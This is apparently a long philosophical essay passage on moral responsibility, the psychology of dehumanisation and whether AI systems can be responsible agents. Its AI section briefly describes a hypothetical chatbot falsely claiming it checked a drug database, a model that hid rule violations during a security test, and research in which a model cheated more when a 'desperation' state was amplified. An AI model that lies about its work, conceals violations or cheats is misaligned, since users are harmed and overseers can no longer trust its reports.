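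But people can direct their resentment at the wrong target. In 1386, a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. If a community's practices alone determined who was responsible, the sow would have been responsible. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who develops Strawson's approach, avoids this conclusion by arguing that our practices include a commitment to fairness, and that it is unfair to blame a creature for failing to meet a demand it could not understand. This is a good answer, but it makes responsibility depend on the creature's abilities as well as on our relationship with it.

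David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility that people ordinarily treat as one when they blame someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, *attributability* concerns what an action shows about someone's character, *answerability* concerns the judgements behind it, and *accountability* concerns how much regard the person had for others. Someone may have one kind without having all three.

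Susan Wolf's example of JoJo shows why Shoemaker's distinctions are useful. An evil dictator brings up his son JoJo to be like him, and JoJo grows up to imprison and torture people without seeing anything wrong in it. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that he was acting wrongly. With Shoemaker's distinctions, we can say that JoJo's cruelty belongs to his character and that he can answer for his judgements, for example by telling us why he ordered an arrest, while doubting that he is fully accountable. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think JoJo's contempt for his victims is enough to make him blameworthy, whatever caused it.

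The same distinctions apply to less extreme cases. The six-year-old can explain that she wanted to see the flames, so she is answerable to some extent, although she is hardly accountable for the shopkeeper's loss. A dog may be gentle or bad-tempered, which is at least a little like having a character. If responsibility has several parts and each comes in degrees, there need not be a single point that separates humans from other animals.

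### Responsibility is not a pie

Humans would be no less responsible if other beings were responsible too. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the opposite view the pie fallacy, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. Suppose a gunman kills a man with a single shot. Now suppose a second gunman fires at the same time, and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. The first gunman has done exactly what he did before, so he can't claim to be only half responsible because someone else fired too.

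Kaiserman thinks that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on how much her action contributed to it, how sensitive she was to reasons when she acted, and how well she could have foreseen the result. Other people can affect these things. If it took both bullets to kill the victim, Kaiserman holds that each gunman is less responsible for the death, because his shot was only part of the cause. But the same would be true of the first gunman if the second gun had gone off by itself on a shelf. He is less responsible because his own shot contributed less, whether or not anybody else is responsible for the other one.

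Michael Zimmerman, who criticised the pie fallacy in 1985, denies that it makes any difference whether a second bullet was needed. His view is attractive, since the gunman fired a shot that he expected to kill. Kaiserman distinguishes blame from responsibility for the outcome, so he can accept that the gunman may deserve just as much blame.

Compensation works differently. If a victim has lost £10,000, the payments should normally add up to £10,000, so each wrongdoer may pay less when there are more of them. This may be one reason people think of responsibility itself as something to divide.

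The point also applies to species. If another animal became responsible for what it did to the sea, trawler crews would be just as responsible for their catches as they are now.

### Companies and other groups

There may already be responsible agents that are not human beings. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, with judgements that can differ from those of their members.

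Suppose three directors of a ferry company are deciding whether to fit lights that warn the captain when the bow doors are open. They agree that the company should fit them if crews sometimes forget to close the doors *and* the lights would help.

| Director | Do crews forget? | Would lights help? | Fit the lights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Petra | No | Yes | No |
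| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on all three questions, the company accepts both reasons for fitting the lights and then refuses to fit them. It could not coherently defend that decision. To avoid this, the directors could vote only on the two reasons and let those votes determine the decision. The company would then fit the lights, although two of its three directors think it should not. List and Pettit infer that a group that keeps its judgements consistent can reach conclusions that most of its members reject, so we cannot simply work out the group's view from its members' views.

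In their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, since it can receive a warning, consider it and change its procedures. Fischer and Ravizza's requirements would also lead us to look for these abilities.

Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found failures throughout the company, and there had been similar incidents before. Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter, but the case collapsed. The company's poor internal communication helped to protect the employees by making it hard to prove that they had known about the earlier incidents.

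The main objection is that a company's members carry all of its responsibility. Even if no manager could have foreseen this disaster, some let the reporting system decay or never set up a proper one. Kaiserman compares them to a doctor who skips a compulsory training session on a dangerous drug and later harms a patient with it. She did not know about the danger when she gave the drug, but she is responsible because she should have gone to the training. He suspects that we can trace most supposed cases of purely collective responsibility back to individuals in this way.

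Tracing probably works for much of what happened on the *Herald*, but it may not work in every case. Suppose forty employees each overlook something minor over twenty years, and together these oversights cause a disaster that kills two hundred people. Each employee may deserve a mild reproach, but forty mild reproaches do not seem an adequate response to so many deaths. List and Pettit can say that the company should have noticed the pattern, even if no single employee could have. Both the company and its staff may be fully responsible, since holding one responsible does not reduce the responsibility of the other.

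A critic can also say that punishing a company is unfair, because fines fall on shareholders and workers who did nothing wrong. Kaiserman answers that imprisoning a guilty father also harms his children, and we do not usually conclude that he must go free.

List and Pettit therefore have a reasonable case that not every responsible agent is human. But a company can understand a complaint only because someone who works there understands it. A person who believes in human uniqueness can accept that companies are responsible and still hold that all responsibility depends on human minds.

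## Whether belief in human uniqueness protects people

Even if dignity and responsibility do not require humans to be unique, people might treat each other better if they believe humans are unique. For example, a care assistant may work nights alone with a woman who has advanced dementia and will not remember by morning whether anyone came when she called. He has probably never read any philosophy about the basis of equality. Her safety may depend on his simple conviction that she is a human being and that human beings are not animals.

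The practical argument for keeping this belief runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people protect the weakest humans because they think every human being stands far above every animal.
2. People who come to think that humans differ from animals only in degree will start to ask where each human falls on the scale.
3. They will find it easier to treat weak humans worse than to treat animals better, because they benefit from using animals.
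4. So we should keep the belief in human uniqueness, even if philosophers can do without it.

Adler feared that an elite would be *justified* in mistreating others if humans differed from animals only in degree. The practical argument is that mistreatment would become more common, whether or not it was justified. That is a psychological claim, so researchers can test it.

Some psychologists predict that belief in human uniqueness puts people at risk. Costello (2012), in *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*, notes that slaveholders described black people as apes and Nazis described Jews as rats. Such comparisons degrade people only if the audience already thinks apes and rats are far beneath humans. Costello and her supervisor, Gordon Hodson, therefore argue that belief in a sharp line between humans and animals gives people a way to treat other humans as less than human. If people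 thought better of animals, comparing someone to an animal would do less harm.

Both predictions could be partly right, because people who believe in human uniqueness usually believe both that animals count for little and that every human being ranks above them. Someone convinced that every human ranks above the animals would reject Nazi propaganda that portrayed Jews as rats. But someone convinced only that animals count for little could rank anyone he despises among them. Researchers have mostly measured how far above animals people place humans in general, which does not tell us whether they place *every* human there.

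### Two ways of making the same comparison

In the main experiment in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization* (Costello and Hodson, 2010), participants read one of four editorials, which described animals as similar to humans, humans as similar to animals, animals as inferior to humans, or humans as superior to animals. They then rated immigrants to Canada. Those who had read that animals are similar to humans credited immigrants with more of the emotions and traits that people consider uniquely human. They also felt more empathy for immigrants and were more likely to see immigrants and Canadians as one group. Participants who responded in these ways had more favourable attitudes to immigrants. Even highly prejudiced participants saw immigrants as more human after reading that animals are similar to humans.

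Costello reports that people who read the editorial describing humans as similar to animals had negative attitudes to immigrants, much like those who read the editorials stressing the divide. People who read that animals are similar to humans had less negative attitudes. This difference is surprising, since both editorials described humans and animals as alike.

Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, use a theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky to explain why an animal seems more like us when the comparison starts with the animal. When people compare one thing to another, they go through the features of the first and check whether the second has them. A person who asks how pigs are like humans thinks of hunger, fear and pain, which humans also have. A person who asks how humans are like pigs thinks of many things that pigs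 lack, such as novels and parliaments. Bastian and colleagues also mention an Australian advertisement that compared humans with animals to sell more beef. In it, the actor Sam Neill danced with an orangutan and said that humans eat red meat by instinct.

In their third study, Bastian and colleagues asked 109 Canadian students, none of them vegetarian, to write a short essay on one of three topics. The students then marked the animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to intervene if members of certain minorities, such as Muslims or immigrants, were treated unfairly. For the second question, the researchers left out the 19 students who belonged to one of these minorities.

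| Essay topic | Average number of animals marked | Average concern for minorities |
|---|---|---|
| How animals are similar to humans | 14.6 | 82.8 |
| How humans are similar to animals | 10.7 | 71.4 |
| How telephones are similar to computers | 10.9 | 77.0 |

Students who wrote about how animals resemble humans marked more animals than either of the other groups did, by about six-tenths of a standard deviation. The result for minorities is less clear. Students who wrote about how animals resemble humans showed more concern for minorities than those who wrote about how humans resemble animals, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (p = 0.011), but neither group differed reliably from the students who wrote about telephones (p = 0.188 and p = 0.221). The first comparison may have increased concern for minorities, or the second may have reduced it. Bastian and colleagues favour the first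 explanation, but they support it with an analysis that combines the telephone group with the group that wrote about how humans resemble animals.

If a larger experiment confirmed the drop from 77 to 71, it would give the practical argument some support by suggesting that people care less about minorities when they are encouraged to think of humans as mere animals. But if it also confirmed the rise from 77 to 83, people could safely give up the sharp line between humans and animals by learning how much animals have in common with us. Darwin's view that the difference is one of degree is compatible with emphasizing either how much humans are like animals or how much animals are like humans.

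### Whether the tests measure dehumanisation

Costello and Hodson measured dehumanisation partly by asking participants which emotions immigrants feel, a common method in psychology. Researchers who use it count guilt, remorse and compassion as uniquely human, and fear and anger as shared with other species. If participants say that foreigners feel less remorse than their own group does, the researchers infer that participants see foreigners as less human.

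Remorse and compassion are also signs of a kind person, so someone who thinks that immigrants feel little compassion may simply think they are unkind. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, checked how common this problem is. They collected the emotion words from earlier studies and had 600 people rate them. Some people rated how uniquely human each emotion is, and others rated how kind a person who often feels it is likely to be. In 79.6 per cent of 152 studies, the uniquely human emotions were rated significantly kinder than the shared ones. In the ten most cited papers, the figure was 95.5 per cent.

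In *Dehumanization after all*, a reply to earlier criticism of this kind, the psychologist Jeroen Vaes objects that most researchers have balanced pleasant and unpleasant traits or emotions. This does not fully answer the criticism, because guilt is unpleasant to feel but a sign of decency. Bunce and colleagues also describe experiments by Enock and colleagues that included unkind emotions people consider uniquely human, such as arrogance and contempt. Participants readily attributed these to groups they did not belong to.

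If this is right, much ordinary prejudice does not depend on drawing a line between humans and animals. A man who thinks his neighbours are arrogant and contemptuous sees them as bad people, since arrogance and contempt are human faults. Reading that animals are similar to humans may still make people kinder to immigrants, but perhaps not for the reason Costello and Hodson give.

People also dehumanise others openly, for example by calling them animals. In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) described animals to children and adults as having humanlike mental states. This did not make either group less inclined to compare people to animals. The result counts against Costello and Hodson's account, which is supposed to explain such open comparisons. But this was a single experiment with brief descriptions, and years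 of living with animals or learning about them might still have an effect.

### What the surveys add

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments do, and in most of them belief in human superiority is associated with prejudice. *Bigotry and the human-animal divide* (Syropoulos, Lifshin and colleagues, 2022) used surveys from 45 countries to test whether people who deny that humans developed from other animals are more prejudiced. The surveys covered 60,703 people in nationally representative samples and another 2,846 online. According to UMass Amherst's *Disbelief in Human Evolution Linked to Greater Prejudice and Racism*, Americans who did not believe in human evolution had more racist attitudes and were more willing to support discrimination against black people, immigrants and LGBTQ people. The researchers found similar patterns in Eastern Europe, Muslim countries and Israel.

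The researchers told IFLScience, in *People who don't believe in evolution may be more prejudiced against minorities*, that the correlation between disbelief in evolution and prejudice was generally small but consistent, and that it held when they took religiousness, political views, income and education into account. It is therefore less likely to exist only because religious conservatives are both more prejudiced and more doubtful about evolution. But a survey measures religiousness with a few questions, so some of its influence can remain. One of the researchers, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *"Darwinism" confers tolerance* (2022), said that some theories predict the opposite of this result, and that belief in evolution seems to have "pretty positive effects". The surveys do not show that it has any effects, because nobody assigned people at random to believe in evolution. Growing up among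 a wide mix of neighbours, for example, may make people both more tolerant and more open to science.

Denying evolution is also different from believing that humans are unique. Many Catholics accept that the human body evolved and still believe that humans have a nature no animal shares. These surveys count them as believers in evolution, although they hold the belief that, according to the practical argument, protects people.

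A 2024 study by the psychologist Jaeger comes closer to the question because it measured belief in human supremacy. Among 56,759 people in 46 European countries, those who held this belief more strongly tended to be more prejudiced against other humans.

Costello combined six samples from her own research group, 518 people in all, and found an average correlation of 0.34 between believing in a human–animal divide and prejudice. Differences in that belief therefore account for about 12 per cent of the variation in prejudice. In the largest sample, which was unpublished at the time, the correlation was only 0.15, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the variation.

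A liking for hierarchy, which psychologists call social dominance orientation, could explain much of this. People who have more of it are more likely both to put humans above animals and to look down on immigrants. If it causes both attitudes, convincing these people that pigs are clever might not change how they see immigrants. Costello asked 139 students what causes people to dehumanise others, and they ranked belief in a human–animal divide last of fifteen possible causes. The students who held that belief more strongly were also more prejudiced, so she concludes that people don't notice how it affects them. But the students may have been right, since the belief could go with prejudice without causing it.

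### From opinions to behaviour

Most of these researchers asked people about their opinions, and someone who scores 83 for willingness to defend Muslims may not defend them in practice. Costello also reviews studies of behaviour. In 1975, Albert Bandura and colleagues asked participants to give electric shocks to people whom others had described in neutral, humanising or dehumanising terms. Participants chose stronger shocks for those described as animalistic and rotten. Phillip Goff and colleagues reported in 2008 that courts were more likely to sentence black defendants to death if news stories had portrayed them as more apelike.

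Comparing people to animals may therefore be dangerous, but a person described as rotten might receive stronger shocks because he seems wicked rather than like an animal. We can't tell from either study whether the people who gave the shocks or passed the sentences believed in a sharp line between humans and animals. Someone can use an animal insult without having any view about human uniqueness.

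Defenders of the practical argument worry most about infants, people with severe disabilities and people with dementia, but these researchers mainly asked about immigrants and about racial, religious and sexual minorities. People usually dislike a minority because they see it as a threat or a rival, and few see people with dementia that way. Neglect seems a greater danger to people with dementia than hatred, and belief in human uniqueness might make their carers more attentive even if it does nothing to reduce racism.

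### Robots on the other side of the line

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, suggested that thinking about robots would make differences of race and religion seem less important, because people would compare humans with machines and see all humans as one group. They called this feeling panhumanism. Six studies, with 3,312 participants in total, supported the idea. In one, participants reminded of robot workers divided wages more equally between their own group and outsiders, although only in a simulated economy.

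This is some of the best evidence for the practical argument because it suggests that a contrast with something non-human can bring people together. But a common rival, such as Williams's imaginary aliens, may be enough to produce the effect, even if no one believes that humans have a unique nature. The effect also depends on how people think about the robots. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* notes that the countries automating fastest have high levels of prejudice. It reports the researchers' suggestion that solidarity is more likely when people picture robots replacing human workers than when jobs disappear gradually with no obvious cause.

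Other experiments do not fit even this explanation. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people who imagined a robot taking their job became more likely to decide that immigrants should lose theirs first. A worker who thinks jobs are limited may see immigrants as rivals rather than as fellow humans.

Humanlike machines can also affect how people see one another. Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* found that people attribute a humanlike mind to artificial agents that seem socially and emotionally skilled, but still consider these agents less human than people. Participants then judged actual people to be less human too, as if the agents had lowered the standard. This did not happen when the agents had abilities that no human could have, or when they seemed clever but not emotional.

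Kim and McGill also looked at behaviour. In one study described in their *Methodological Details Appendix*, people gave less to charity after encountering an artificial agent that looked more human. In another, people who had encountered a more emotionally skilled agent were more likely to see others as machine-like, though not as animal-like. They were also more likely to choose an Amazon gift card, which the researchers treated as a sign of indifference to how a company treats its workers.

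The results support a modest version of the practical argument, that making machines seem more like people can lead us to treat people worse. But they do not show that people need to believe humans differ in kind from machines. A designer could avoid the effect by making the machine speak less emotionally or giving it an obviously inhuman ability, without telling users anything about human nature.

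Contempt for machines can also harm people. *Extended AI Aversion* reports that people deny humanness to those who use AI. In one scenario, a manager uses an algorithm to assess recorded job interviews. He is as human as a manager who watches the recordings himself, so a strong sense that machines are beneath us does not guarantee that all people will benefit.

### People who move the line

The practical argument assumes that people might give up their belief in human uniqueness if they learn that something else has our abilities. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found that people may instead change their minds about which abilities matter. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in the main test read an article about either an AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who read about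 AI gave higher ratings to traits they thought machines lacked, such as personality, morality and relationships.

If people respond this way outside experiments, the belief is harder to destroy than defenders of the practical argument fear. By basing the definition of humanity on relationships rather than logic, the change might even help someone like Ada, who cannot reason well but has a personality and people who love her. Santoro and Monin did not test whether people treat someone like her better after reading about AI. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they also ask whether people who use AI every day still feel threatened by its advances. If these users don't, they may stop redefining what makes humans unique.

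### Useful and true

Researchers could better test the practical argument by randomly assigning care homes to train their staff with material that either presents humans as unique in kind or stresses how much humans and animals share. Inspectors who did not know which training each home had used could record how quickly staff answered calls at night. If residents fared worse where staff had learned about similarities, this would support the practical argument. If they fared better, or if staff who had learned that humans are unique treated foreign colleagues worse, this would support Costello and Hodson.

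Even a clear result would not show whether humans are unique, because a false belief can still improve people's behaviour. A shop assistant may be more honest if he believes that the late owner's ghost watches the till. Adler asked whether a brain is enough for conceptual thought, and we cannot settle that by studying how care assistants behave. If believers turned out to be more prejudiced, that would not refute human uniqueness either, since people can draw cruel conclusions from a true belief.

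The belief can also affect how people judge the evidence. *Defending humankind* (2023) describes experiments in which people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. This bias was stronger among people who think that only humans are creative, so they may discount evidence that could show they are wrong.

Teaching human uniqueness only because it is useful is risky. If a care assistant respects a woman in his care because he thinks no animal or machine could have a mind like a human's, convincing evidence that chimpanzees or computers have such minds could weaken his reason for answering when she calls. It would be safer to teach him to answer because she is frightened and needs help, which no discovery about other minds would change.

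## Whether artificial agents can be morally responsible

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that her new tablets are safe to take with her old ones. It says it has checked the combination in a database. It could have done so, and would have found the combination marked as dangerous, but it didn't, and she ends up in hospital. A human pharmacist who did this would deserve blame for being careless and for lying. The question is whether the chatbot deserves blame, whoever else is at fault.

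Such chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Several writers deny that such programs could be morally responsible. Some of their arguments would exclude every machine, while others exclude only machines built in a certain way. The difference matters because engineers can change the design.

### Conscience and a life of one's own

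Leo XIV's encyclical denies that AI systems can be morally responsible. He writes that they have no body, undergo no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain and do not mature through relationships, so they do not know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He adds that they lack a moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil, grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation or answer for the consequences of their actions. He describes their learning as statistical adaptation, unlike the growth of a person shaped by choices, mistakes and forgiveness.

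Part of this argument is circular if it treats AI systems' failure to bear responsibility as a reason for saying they lack a conscience, and then treats their lack of a conscience as the reason they fail to bear responsibility. The rest is reasonable. Having a conscience requires understanding what good and evil mean to people, and people come to understand this by living a life that can go well or badly. A six-year-old who burns down a shop will learn what she did to its owner partly by losing things she cares about.

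AI lacks most of the things Leo XIV lists because of how engineers have built it so far. They could give an AI system a robot body and let it spend years in human company. He also says that AI lacks a "spiritual perspective", and a Catholic who believes that God creates each human soul directly will think that no engineer can supply one. That would exclude any machine, however it is built, but only people who share the belief have reason to accept this.

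The Catholic Church teaches that some angels sinned, so even in Leo XIV's tradition, responsibility does not strictly require a body or a childhood. On this view, responsibility depends on understanding good and evil. Humans come to understand these by living a human life. Leo XIV infers that AI systems understand nothing because they have not lived such a life, but this inference fails if there is another way to learn about good and evil.

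### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues from the way language models work. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, reaches his conclusion in five steps:

1. Only an agent that can bind itself by commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and it has to be able to take its actions as its own.
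3. An agent like this has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot take their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet explains the second step with a thermometer. If it shows 22°C in a cold room, it has malfunctioned but not made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to her. Similarly, a person who promises to come can later recognise that she has failed to keep her word.

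The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. A language model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the program then usually picks one at random, favouring the probable ones. The pharmacy's chatbot might therefore give the next customer a different answer to the same question. Keshet points out that this only looks like choosing, since randomness does not make anyone the author of an answer. He says the same of newer models that write out their reasoning or compare several candidate answers. In his view, they select an answer because it is likely, frequent or high-scoring, not because they recognise a reason as a reason.

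He is right that sampling is not choosing, but this settles less than his title suggests. An operator can turn off the random draw and have the program always take the most probable token, and this would not change whether the chatbot is responsible. Random activity in a person's neurons is not choosing either. If a model ever chooses, it does so in the processing that makes one answer more probable than another.

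Keshet gives two reasons for thinking that language models do not understand anything. The first is that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for grasping what is true. But natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, and it produced creatures that understand things. The second is that models do not sample during training. This leaves out reinforcement learning, a stage that developers now rely on, in which a model produces its own answers and the developers' software adjusts it according to how well those answers succeed.

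Keshet's other reason comes from two older arguments. John Searle held in 1980 that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols have no meaning of their own if they connect only to other symbols. Many models now process images and sound as well as text, but Keshet replies that they still rely heavily on text and often describe things that an image does not show.

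Searle's argument would exclude every digital computer, however it is trained, but Harnad's would not exclude a robot that learned the word "cup" by handling cups. Keshet limits his conclusion to systems that learn by predicting tokens, and he allows that meaningful thoughts may be entirely physical. So he needs Harnad's argument more than Searle's, and systems with better cameras and hands might one day overcome Harnad's objection.

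Language models can also write sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another write a defence of breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. He cites a 2025 study in which Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported that language models showed stronger biases than people in judging moral dilemmas. The models were more inclined than people to favour doing nothing, and most leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Developers have since replaced those models, and wording affects people's judgements too, but the finding fits Keshet's description.

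A student in a debating club also defends both sides of a question, but she has opinions of her own to go back to, and her friends can hold her to them. This is the best part of Keshet's argument. If the chatbot promises to ask a doctor and the customer's next conversation starts with no record of it, nothing remains that could keep the promise. The pharmacy could store the chatbot's promises, but that would still not be enough, because a list of promises binds nobody unless someone takes it as a reason to act.

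### Aversions that an operator can delete

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, assume that people hold one another to account in order to maintain and improve society. This works only if those who face penalties reliably want to avoid them. Humans do, because we have limited lives, hate the thought of spending years in jail, and cannot get rid of such aversions. We can also understand rules and negotiate over them.

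Many social animals have lasting aversions but cannot negotiate. AI systems can arguably understand the text of a rule, but an operator or a hacker can remove any aversion a developer puts in. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only adult humans who share enough culture to communicate have both abilities, so only they should count as moral agents. The argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, which is an advantage because there is no agreed way to measure consciousness.

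Schmitz and Bryson say that digital systems can "never" rationally be treated as moral agents, but their argument applies only to systems whose motives other people can rewrite. They consider a machine with built-in motives that nobody could alter, and reply that it would still be unsuitable for a government office, which depends on varied people of roughly equal power keeping one another in check. This is a good reason not to give the machine the job, but it does not show that the machine could do no wrong, since a tyrant is no less to blame for being more powerful than his subjects.

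A person's responsibility also does not depend on how easily they can be deterred. A man who took a pill that removed his fear of prison and then robbed a bank would be no less guilty. Schmitz and Bryson can answer that institutions have to suit most people, whom penalties do influence. Their argument then explains why a society should not rely on threatening machines, but it leaves open whether a machine could be at fault.

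Another denial starts from biology. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the enactivist view that an agent must set its own boundaries, have standards that come from what it needs to exist, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar arguably does all this, whereas the chatbot needs nothing from the customer to continue existing. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude on these grounds that current language models are not agents at all, though an artificial organism that had to keep itself alive might pass their test. But the test was not meant to identify responsible agents, and it is hard to see why a being that understood a promise would also need a metabolism to be blamed for breaking it.

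### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out an early version of the contrary view in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They called something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which its state changes. An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level at which we describe it. The pharmacy's chatbot could easily qualify if it learns from its conversations.

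They called this a "mind-less morality". It lets people say that the chatbot did something bad without first settling whether it has thoughts. It would also let people call the Newfoundland dog's rescue of a child morally good, although Darwin said people do not call it moral.

But Floridi and Sanders held only that an artificial agent can be accountable for harm, not that it is responsible or a fit target of blame. By "accountable" they meant that the agent is the source of the harm and that people may act against it by monitoring, modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson object that people already deal with faulty or hostile software this way, and that nobody swats a fly to hold it responsible. They are right that the word "accountable" adds little here. Floridi and Sanders made it easier for a machine to count as a moral agent by lowering the requirements, which does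 not help answer whether a machine can be blamed.

### Free will as the best explanation

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that companies can be responsible, but List requires more of machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he says that an agent has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has more than one option open to it, and controls what it does through those goals and beliefs. He proposes that we look for the best explanation of a system's behaviour. If we can't explain it well without treating the system as choosing between options, that is good evidence that it does choose.

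List applies the test to a chess computer and a thermostat, and both fail it. A simple mechanical description explains just as much about a thermostat as saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. But a mechanical description explains less about a person. When a committee member raises her arm, we learn far more from knowing that she intended to vote yes than from a list of her neurons' states.

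List argues that a computer can have several options open to it even if its calculations settle everything it does, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The complete state of the machine may allow only one next step, while a description of its goals and beliefs leaves several open, and List holds that the second description is the one that matters for choice. He says the same about people and their brains. On this view, being predictable does not take away free will either. For example, List dislikes alcohol, and his friends know that he will order a soft drink, but he still chooses it.

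List's argument is a good reply to the claim that a chatbot is "just statistics", since a pharmacist could equally be called just neurons. It does not show that a given chatbot has beliefs, which List leaves to research, and he does not claim that any current system has free will. Further research may also change some verdicts. If engineers found a simple way to explain every answer from a model's calculations, the case for treating the model as a chooser would weaken.

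List holds that free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He thinks that great apes probably have free will but shouldn't be blamed for what they do, because responsibility also requires moral cognition. He also separates free will from consciousness, so on his view a system that felt nothing could still choose. The pharmacy's chatbot might then have chosen to say that it had checked the database. To be responsible for the lie, it would also have to understand that deceiving the customer was wrong.

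### A machine that refuses

For a Kantian, a responsible machine would have dignity as well as duties, since Kant based dignity on the ability to give oneself the moral law. In *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans*, Matthias (2020) asks how anyone could tell that a machine had this ability. Good behaviour would not show it, because a robot under remote control may behave perfectly. He compares this to a car rolling straight down a hill. The driver finds out that she is steering only when she turns the wheel. Matthias therefore treats reasoned dissent as the sign of autonomy, where the machine refuses instructions because of its own deliberation and values.

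Dissent is less decisive than he suggests, since the person with the remote control can also make the robot refuse. Chatbots already refuse to help make poisons and give moral reasons for refusing, but their developers trained them to do this. A model's refusal would be more impressive if it refused its own developers for reasons nobody had taught it, and kept to those reasons in unfamiliar cases. Even this standard may be unfair. A woman whose parents raised her as a pacifist may refuse to fight, and few people would think her refusal is less her own because they taught her. It is her own because she can examine what they taught her and could come to reject it.

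Breaking a rule is not the same as dissenting from it. Fourie mentions a model that invented false identities during a security test and then disguised what it had done. Someone who hides a violation is usually trying to avoid the rule, not arguing that it is wrong.

Matthias also suggests that only an individual could have Kantian dignity, since whatever has dignity has no equivalent. This would count against attributing dignity to a program that runs in ten thousand identical copies. But if someone made an exact copy of a woman, it would still be wrong to kill the original. Kant's point was that no substitute makes up for treating a person as a mere thing, and this can be true even when a substitute exists.

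### States that resemble feelings

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, and he was less certain than the Pope. Olah leads a team that studies what happens inside language models. He said that his team keeps finding structures that mirror results from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but that he did not know what this means (Olah, 2026).

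Olah named no studies, but Anthropic had published research on both introspection and emotion. In 2025 its researcher Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected the pattern and correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also added the word's pattern to the model's earlier processing, the model tended to say it had intended the word and make up a reason for it.

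The second result bears on Keshet's claim that models produce outputs without self-reference or ownership. To disown the stray word, the model seems to have compared it with what it had been preparing to say. This is a small part of taking an action as one's own, but it is not commitment, and Lindsey stressed that the ability was unreliable. The model also invented a reason, which is less damaging than it looks because people do this too. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, many participants explained why they had picked a photograph they had in fact rejected.

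In research on emotion published in 2026, Anthropic found patterns inside a model that correspond to emotions such as desperation. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat. The pattern therefore does some of what desperation does in people, which is what Olah meant by "functionally".

The main objection is that a state can affect behavior as an emotion does without anyone feeling it. A novelist keeps track of her character's grief to write his next line, though she may be cheerful herself. A model that learned to continue human writing would also need to keep track of grief, whether or not it felt any. Olah himself compared training a model to bringing a fictional character to life. His team would probably have found such states even if the model felt nothing, so the discovery is weak evidence of feeling.

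Philosophers called functionalists reply that an emotion is just a state that plays the right role, so any state with a similar enough role would be an emotion. But fear in people also involves a racing heart, a body in danger and a memory of past harm. A language model's states play only part of that role, so even a functionalist can doubt that present models are afraid. Leo XIV's flat denial goes beyond the evidence too, though it is a reasonable guess. Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people believe about its models, and Olah told his audience that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Researchers outside the company should therefore repeat these experiments.

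Even if models had feelings, that would not make them morally responsible. Mice feel fear, but people do not hold them responsible for what they do. The findings on emotion bear mainly on whether a model is a moral patient, and the findings on introspection bear on whether it could be a moral agent.

### What observers would need to find

The table applies each position to present language models, and includes Korsgaard's account of self-government.

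| Position | What observers would need to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | An understanding of good and evil that comes from a life of its own | None, and no answer the system gave could prove it |
| Keshet | Thoughts that mean something to the system, and actions it treats as its own and stands by | Unreliable signs that models can tell their own words from planted ones |
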